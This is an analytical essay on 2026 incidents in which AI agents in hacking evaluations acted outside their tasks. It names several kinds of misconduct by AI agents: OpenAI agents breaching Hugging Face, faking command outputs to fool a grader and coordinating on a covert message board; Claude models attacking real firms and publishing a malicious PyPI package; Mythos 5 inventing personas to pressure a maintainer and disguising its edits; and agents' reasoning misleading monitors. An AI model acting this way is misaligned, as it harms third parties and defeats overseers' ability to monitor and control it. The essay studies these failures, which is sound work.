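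Human-like descriptions make this worse. In its announcement, Anthropic attributed the blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning". The evidence was largely what the models wrote before they acted, but written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acts as it does. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which hints often changed a model's answers, but its chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint only 20 to 30% of the time.

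The choice of words has practical consequences. If Gemini had resisted shutdown out of a wish to survive, rewriting the prompt should not have helped. It did help, and the Google DeepMind team only thought of trying it because they took a more mundane explanation seriously. Terrace's discovery ended the claim that apes had learned language, because language was the thing in dispute, but the sceptic's slogan is about harm. An agent that disables a monitor after an overzealous instruction has still disabled it, even though the agent may not deserve the word "scheming". Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they think the danger may be real.

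### From the laboratory to ordinary use

One clear run can show that a behaviour is possible, and comparing runs, as Højmark and Palisade did, shows what triggers it. Neither method measures how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, which also depends on how often agents meet the triggering conditions. Suppose an office agent resorts to blackmail 96% of the time when it finds both evidence of an affair and a plan to delete the agent. That would produce 96 cases of blackmail per million agents if one agent in ten thousand finds both, but only about one case per ten million agents if one in ten million does. Nobody has measured how often agents meet such conditions, and the published scenarios can't be used to estimate it, because researchers deliberately look for situations in which models misbehave.

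Tests that find no failures have a similar limit. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. A company that ran ten thousand jobs a day with that model could expect a hundred failures daily if its jobs resembled the trials. More trials would help, but only if the model couldn't tell them from real work. Researchers can also base tests on what agents have already done in real use, as Anthropic did when it re-enacted its own incidents of 2026.

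## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The largest real incident of 2026 began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to turn into a working attack. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

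The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. They still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them use a package store inside its research network, and the store fetched software from the internet for them.

### Two months of warnings

The trouble started in training, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on files in Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through the package store, but failed. Four days later another agent needed a file it couldn't get, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately now had a message board. They didn't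 have to break into anything to create it, because OpenAI had given them all the same login to the store.

By 26 May agents had found a flaw in the store and used it to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around that time. On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym used another previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced the activity to the test. They saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

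The agents kept control of the store for another week, until their traffic crashed it on 4 July. This time OpenAI's staff found the unauthorised administrator account. They took the store offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and set up a clean copy. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

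The decision of 27 June is the best single piece of evidence for those who blame carelessness. OpenAI's staff read the log and let the job continue, whereas the engineer in the delivery company example stops the job after reading the log. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

### The break-in

On 8 July, agents in the new runs got through the rebuilt store and reached the internet. They also started a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Most of those that caused trouble ran on an unreleased research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of that training had taken place while the earlier message board and internet leak existed. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already offered to the public.

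On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents used exposed credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had downloaded four private code repositories, collected credentials for the company's private network and internal messaging service, and copied a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

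Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but the attack was already weakening. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that seem to have done the most to coordinate the attack. Outside investigators think an external process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so ending the runs was probably not a deliberate response to it.

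Hugging Face went public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by a swarm of AI agents, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models that people download from its site. It could tell that AI agents had done the work, but not which model they ran on. It wrote of an "attacker" who might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. To the victim, an accident in somebody else's test looked just like misuse. (Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models to analyse the logs, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.)

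On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised another alert about OpenAI's own package store. That day agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. Some of these agents ran on a third model, also unreleased, and had regained administrator rights with material earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI began stopping the tests within hours of the alert. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which suggested both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

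### Cheating a grader that did not exist

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Most early commentary relied on this account.

OpenAI then invited in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task.

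The agents didn't think this was enough. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of each run to check that the agent had obtained its flag in the intended way. Agents that had already seen a flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the grader to notice. The agents then spent much of their activity on the board looking for a way to fool the grader. This search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find other runs of the test that would show how the grading worked.

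Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most had both interests, with 97 of the 100 expressing some interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", which differs from these findings more in emphasis than in substance.

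The agents broke into Hugging Face because they feared a check that did not exist. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on a grader that read the records, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The difference in motive still matters for judging the danger. An agent that wants only the answer key has a reason to stop once it has it, but an agent that wants to know how somebody will judge its work has no obvious stopping point, because almost any extra access might help it find out. Of the 100 agents, 66 expressed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 44 were partly just exploring. This looks more like pursuing instrumental goals than like cheating on a test.

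It also led some agents to tamper with evidence. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had replaced a command's output with a fake one. All the examples they found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader, hardly ever about fooling people. But people use the same records to investigate incidents, and a method that deceives a grader could deceive them too.

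### What the agents wrote about right and wrong

The instructions told each agent to use only the weakness named in its task and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not allowed. One wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

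A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a fourth vetoed it as social engineering. These cases suggest that training had given the agents some scruples, though these rarely changed what they did. No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the records found only three to six that considered it.

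Some agents also took part in experiments that could end their own runs, because the results would help the others. When one agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is some evidence for Zador and LeCun's view that AI lacks a survival instinct, but these agents still helped attack a company, so lacking that instinct is not much of a safeguard.

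### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation has serious limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. They therefore did not investigate the warning signs in May, how training had produced the behaviour, or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They also say they made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

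A bigger problem is that the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, because the roughly 1,300 records were often millions of tokens long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking title, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the analysts lying, but they could not rule it out.

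The size of the message board is fairly certain because it comes largely from simple text searches. The percentages for motives are much less certain because they depend on one AI's reading of what other AIs wrote, and the investigators had no time to check them closely.

### Unsolvable tasks and rewarded shortcuts

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever answered correctly in OpenAI's internal attempts. These 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% figure counts each task once, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one, and they discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

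This matches the sandbox calculation, where an agent left because it had no chance of success inside. (The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to do as intended, which is more than the 22% that no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high or models have got some right answers by unintended routes.)

An impossible task explains why an agent would look for another way, but not why it would attack a stranger's servers. OpenAI looked for an explanation in the records of the training runs behind the prototype and found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post on a practice website so that the post displayed a particular time. The site offered no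 way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded that too. This kind of probing became more common over at least part of one training run.

It would be hard to write a rule that forbids all such behaviour without also forbidding useful work. OpenAI points out that finding a hidden shortcut is often what people want from a capable agent. Someone who asked for a post with a certain timestamp might be pleased to get one and never ask how the agent did it.

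The prototype's persistence made things worse. Its agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to join the message board. A human worker who can't do a job normally says so, but in ExploitGym only a flag counted, so an agent that honestly reported an impossible task would have scored no better than one that did nothing.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The record suggests that this combination was not especially rare, at least at OpenAI. Agents set up a message board in May and did so again within days of OpenAI wiping the package store in July. They used the store to reach the internet in May, before the summer's ExploitGym runs, and three models eventually took part in break-ins of some kind. But all of this happened in one company's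 research network and centred on the same badly isolated package store, so it is weak evidence of how often agents elsewhere would behave this way.

### Whether the models went rogue

Many experts objected to the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a security professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards and that the models were not pursuing a goal they had chosen themselves. Newport argued that systems entered for ExploitGym are designed to get around internet restrictions and hack into servers.

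They are right that the test made the incident much more likely. The test required hacking and selected for skill at it, and OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse. But Woodward's description leaves out what the agents were asked to do. OpenAI asked each one to attack a particular program through a particular weakness, but the agents attacked another company through weaknesses nobody had mentioned. Woodward himself says that the agent's way out was "to cheat", which means it was not doing what it was asked.

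The missing safeguards also explain less of the models' behaviour than they seem to. Some were filters meant mainly to stop people from using the models to hack. Wijk and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol was not a "helpful-only" model, the industry's term for one trained without the usual refusals, and that as far as they know the prototype wasn't either. Reducing refusals probably made both models more likely to hack anyone, but many agents still recognised the limits of their task and ignored them.

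The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, takes a position between the two camps. He is somewhat reassured that the system did not set its own high-level goals and "was just trying to cheat on a test". But he expects more such incidents because nobody has yet built reliable guardrails.

His forecast is more convincing than his reassurance. The overall goal came from OpenAI, but the agents set many smaller goals for themselves and one another, and a single coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents that risked their own runs to help others were not straightforwardly pursuing the score they had been told to get. OpenAI says the models had learned in training that collaborating with other agents was useful, and kept doing it when they were supposed to work alone. Even if this mundane explanation is right, as it probably is, the models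 were acting on something other than their instructions.

Lehmann (2026) interviewed Jerry Kaplan, one of the firmest sceptics, for Quillette in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and teaches at Stanford, said it was "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. The July incident does not contradict him, since the investigators describe agents focused on a test score and report no resentment towards people.

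But Kaplan is rejecting the idea that AI will rebel, and the Hugging Face break-in happened without a rebellion. He doesn't deny that agents can do damage. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, treats agents differently, and lists cybersecurity and product liability among the things that should worry people. Product liability is a good way to think about the July break-in because it covers harm that a product's maker did not intend.

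Other commentators found the incident much more alarming. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi argues that better containment will not be enough as models improve, and that developers must fix the training that produces this behaviour. He then writes, "We do not know how to do that." The incentives that OpenAI found in its training records support his claim that the training needs fixing. He may be too pessimistic about whether developers know how to fix it, given how much the behaviour changed when OpenAI changed the conditions.

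After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the surrounding software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also found that a second model that reviews risky actions in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it checked. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

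These are OpenAI's own findings, made in hindsight, but they are strong evidence for the sceptics' view that ordinary precautions would have made a large difference. They also fit the shutdown experiments, where clearer instructions often removed the resistance. Applied to the July figures, a 100-fold reduction would still leave about 7 attackers instead of 700. That might have been too few to sustain the attack, since most agents joined after others had shown how to do it. But a single agent found the 14 logins and then the first way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and the others built on what it posted. Customers may also run many more agents than OpenAI had in its test, although few customers set hacking tasks that nobody can solve.

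### How much control OpenAI lost

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Whether it was also the first real loss of control depends on the definition. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and for eleven days after they reached the internet on 8 July, OpenAI didn't know about the attack and so couldn't stop it. This was a loss of control under the loose definition used by Uuk and colleagues, but not under stricter ones, because OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it understood what was happening.

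Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses a similar distinction, drawn by the writer Samuel Hammond, between an AI that merely misbehaves and a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. It puts the July incident in the first category. It also considers whether such a model might go further and manipulate Hugging Face's staff, cover its tracks or resist being turned off. The investigation later partly answered these questions, though its findings don't show what a more capable model would do. One agent considered writing to a stranger but gave up the idea when another agent objected. Agents covered their tracks where they thought a grader would look, and gave malicious changes at Hugging Face misleading descriptions. Some accepted the likely end of their own runs.

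OpenAI's own rules require it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The news site Platformer said the July attack seemed to match part of the definition of "critical". OpenAI did not answer when asked, but it later stopped work on the prototype and on models derived from it.

The case meets all three conditions for refuting the sceptic's slogan. The agents acted outside the boundary that OpenAI had set. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and at least one of its users had a private file copied. No person is known to have intended any of it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls it OpenAI's "accidental cyberattack", which is a fair description. A sceptic can still reasonably say that nobody was injured and that careful engineers would have prevented it, but neither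 point justifies the word "never".

The case gives much less support to the fear of an AI that people can't switch off. In the terms used earlier, it was a boundary breach. The agents stored files and ran commands on other people's machines, but the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, and neither OpenAI nor the investigators report that any weights left the company. So OpenAI could end the activity by shutting those computers down. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the prototype's family of models and locking away their weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype. It had missed one little-used version in the family, which its staff found and shut down on 29 July.

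## Other cases in which models acted outside their test environments

OpenAI's admission on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day and had found three cases by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had contacted two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

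The search, which relied on AI agents to look through the records, missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic's staff found these in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review, and they included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those more closely. According to the assessment Anthropic published on 9 September, the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

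### Anthropic's four incidents

All four cases happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Each exercise asked a model to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a flag. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting had given the models access, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, though the models still had their usual safety training.

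The prompts also never listed which systems the models could attack. The statement "You have no internet access" was false here, and it didn't forbid anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to write such limits as instructions, for example "You should not access the internet". A sceptic can fairly say that nobody had told Claude to stay off the internet. This is a better excuse for reaching the internet than for what the models did there.

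Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions failing to break into its fictional target. It then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. In its reasoning, the model plainly called the site and its users real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The same company was attacked in three other runs of the test.

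An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own task impossible by giving the target machine an address that another machine was already using. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another wrong setting. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it found a stranger's machine, used a password stored there to become its administrator, and read one person's private information.

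An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and wrote at length about whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was seeing a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped after it recognised the company's name and declared the company out of bounds.

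The most elaborate case involved Claude Mythos 5. It read that employees of the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package, and that nobody had registered the package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their software. To publish a malicious package under that name, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. After more than a thousand actions, it found a free email service that PyPI accepted, and it published the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen were security firms' automatic scanners. One of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into the firm's live database.

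These runs fit the sandbox calculation fairly well. Opus 4.6 and the research model had no chance of reaching their original targets when they turned elsewhere, and Opus 4.7 had made no progress for most of its run. Anthropic also tested the remedy of giving agents credit for stopping. It replayed the research model's run, adding an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

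### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent.) Anthropic argued that the models had been told they had no internet access and had, "arguably reasonably", assumed that real systems were part of the test. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

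By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both its security and its models. It named two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, it called these biased reasoning and recklessness. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements about them.

The hopeful example also proved hard to reproduce. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment it recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If it tends to repeat its earlier decisions, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

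The September diagnosis adds to the July one. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. People who blame careless engineering can therefore cite all four cases as support, but they can no longer say that the models merely made an honest mistake.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

Much of the new diagnosis comes from a method called resampling. Researchers cut off the record of a run just before an important action, change something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model then acts differently, the edit is probably the reason, which researchers couldn't learn from reading the original record. None of these replays connected to the real internet. In the longer ones, another Claude model made up the responses that the tested model received.

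Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as without the added evidence. In one replay, it wrote that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

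A clearer statement worked better. When the researchers inserted a line saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it instead looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

Anthropic also gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence that the model had encountered during the incident, one piece per copy. The fresh copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions included a clear statement that the system was real. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the real internet, but something about being in the middle of the task kept it from doing so.

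Momentum seems to be part of the explanation. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

This points to a weakness in relying on *k*, the loss that training attaches to crossing a limit. Mythos 5 seems to have learned that attacking real people is wrong; early in the incident it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. Once it decided that the internet was fake, it could continue without breaking that rule as it understood it. A limit that applies only to real victims is only as reliable as the agent's judgement about who is real, and the agent makes that judgement when it would benefit most from wrongly deciding that the victims are not.

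It is much less clear whether Mythos 5 was in any sense lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave some hints of doubts that it hadn't written down, but their output can be false, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence. The replays begin in the middle of a run, with the model's earlier misconduct already on the record, so some of the bad behaviour in them may just continue a pattern. Another limit is that AI graders scored most of the results.

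Whatever the model believed, its biased reasoning misled Anthropic's monitoring, though a chain of thought usually helps people watching an agent. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor flagged only around 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the record of the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

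Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, but it now says that leaving out one kind of practice was a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because it worried that such practice made the model lazy, and because its employees found the version without it more usable. As Hiltzik would point out, people made this choice. They made it because customers like agents that don't give up, and few companies will find it easy to resist that preference.

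### The re-enactments

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulations that recreated parts of the incidents. The main one was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if, for example, the model faked an identity, planted a malicious package or broke into a third party's system. Other tasks were ordinary programming and data work that a model could finish only by probing or breaking its sandbox. Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

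| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary in ordinary work | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other released models across the re-enactments. That is true of the hacking exercise, but Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model, tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did. The sandbox results matter more for the sceptic's case than the 82%, because nobody had asked those models to hack anything. They also give some grounds for optimism, since the two newest models in the table did much better than the others and Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave.

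The only model to attack the simulated Hugging Face was a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat at. It did so in 38% of runs, which supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding models for taking shortcuts helped cause the July break-in.

Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as forecasts. The AI that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour and, as with the blackmail scenarios, nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model also wrote that the environment or the people in it were fake. It was right, which makes its attacks on a fake company easier to excuse, but Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing about a real company.

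### The British test with the internet left on

On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They traced it to an agent running on Mythos 5 and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

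UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox that protected the institute's other systems. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

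Both kinds of behaviour go beyond Anthropic's four incidents, in which the company found no concealment or coordination. The difficulty of the task partly explains the misbehaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

UK AISI found no resulting harm, so this case can't refute the slogan on the test used here. It does provide a check on Anthropic's account, because researchers outside the company studied the same model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst run for UK AISI. Long-running agents periodically replace their full record with a summary, and the researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.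 After 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

This looks worse than Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped the upload. The difference may be that Anthropic put its sentence in the last thing the model read, while UK AISI edited a summary that the model soon moved past. The effect of Anthropic's own reminders also faded within three turns.

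Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between words and actions in six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

METR is due to review both the British incident and Anthropic's four. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but no report on the incidents seems to have appeared by early December. METR published two other reviews of Anthropic in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on a document Anthropic wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI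 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how far AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For now, nearly everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them, although its September account is more critical of the models than its July one.

### Cases at other companies and in earlier tests

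In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, described a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model did so, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

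The most puzzling case appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers about an agent model called ROME. When a firewall raised alarms about their training servers, the researchers first suspected an intruder or a configuration error. They later concluded that the agent itself had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for either. They blamed side effects of reinforcement learning, but their account is brief, which makes it hard to judge what the agent was doing.

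UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists Meta's case among recent incidents in which developers or testers had asked a model only to complete a security exercise. Google has also confirmed a case. The Indian Express reported three victims in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### What stood in the models' way

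News reports called many of these events escapes, but the barriers differed a great deal.

| Case | The boundary | Had people told the model to hack? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Broken, through unknown software flaws | Yes, but a different target |
| Claude Mythos Preview's email | Broken | Yes, to escape |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Left open by mistake | Yes, a fictional company |
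| UK AISI's exercise | Absent, since the institute allowed internet access | Yes, a simulated network |
| Alibaba's ROME | Open to outgoing connections | No |

Only the cases in which a model broke through a boundary are evidence that an AI can defeat a sandbox. In Anthropic's four incidents and UK AISI's, nothing stood between the models and the internet, so those incidents are evidence about what an agent does once it is out.

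The right-hand column supports critics of the word "rogue". In nearly every case people had set the model a hacking task, and attacking a server without authorisation is a much smaller step for an agent that has already spent ten hours attacking servers. Some of this pattern comes from where companies looked, since Anthropic began its search with hacking tests. But its later search covered much other work and found nothing comparable. Hacking tasks make unauthorised attacks much more likely, though agents also try to get around their restrictions during other work. Examples include ROME, the OpenAI agents that sought internet access for a spreadsheet task in May, and the models that tried to leave their sandboxes during simulated office work.

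### Whether any model wanted its freedom

None of these cases shows a model trying to get free for its own sake. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to stop working. Mythos Preview left its sandbox because somebody told it to, and the first thing it did outside was report to a researcher. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The term seems apt because a genie grants a wish literally, in a way that ruins the person who made it.

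Mythos 5's search for cryptocurrency is a good example of an instrumental goal. The search was a step in a larger task, though someone who saw only that step might take it for greed or a bid for independence.

ROME comes closest to an exception, since neither mining nor the outside connection helped with its tasks. If the researchers' account is right, the agent acquired resources it had no evident use for. That could be an early sign of something worrying, or the agent could have been imitating the many scripts on the internet that mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The mining used hardware that Alibaba controlled, and the paper reports no attempt to copy the model.

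The evidence that these models had no private aims comes partly from their written reasoning, which Anthropic has recently learned not to take at face value. Their actions are better evidence. Mythos 5 had access to the open internet for most of a very long run, and it used that time to try to win a game.

### Why the incidents don't add up to a rate

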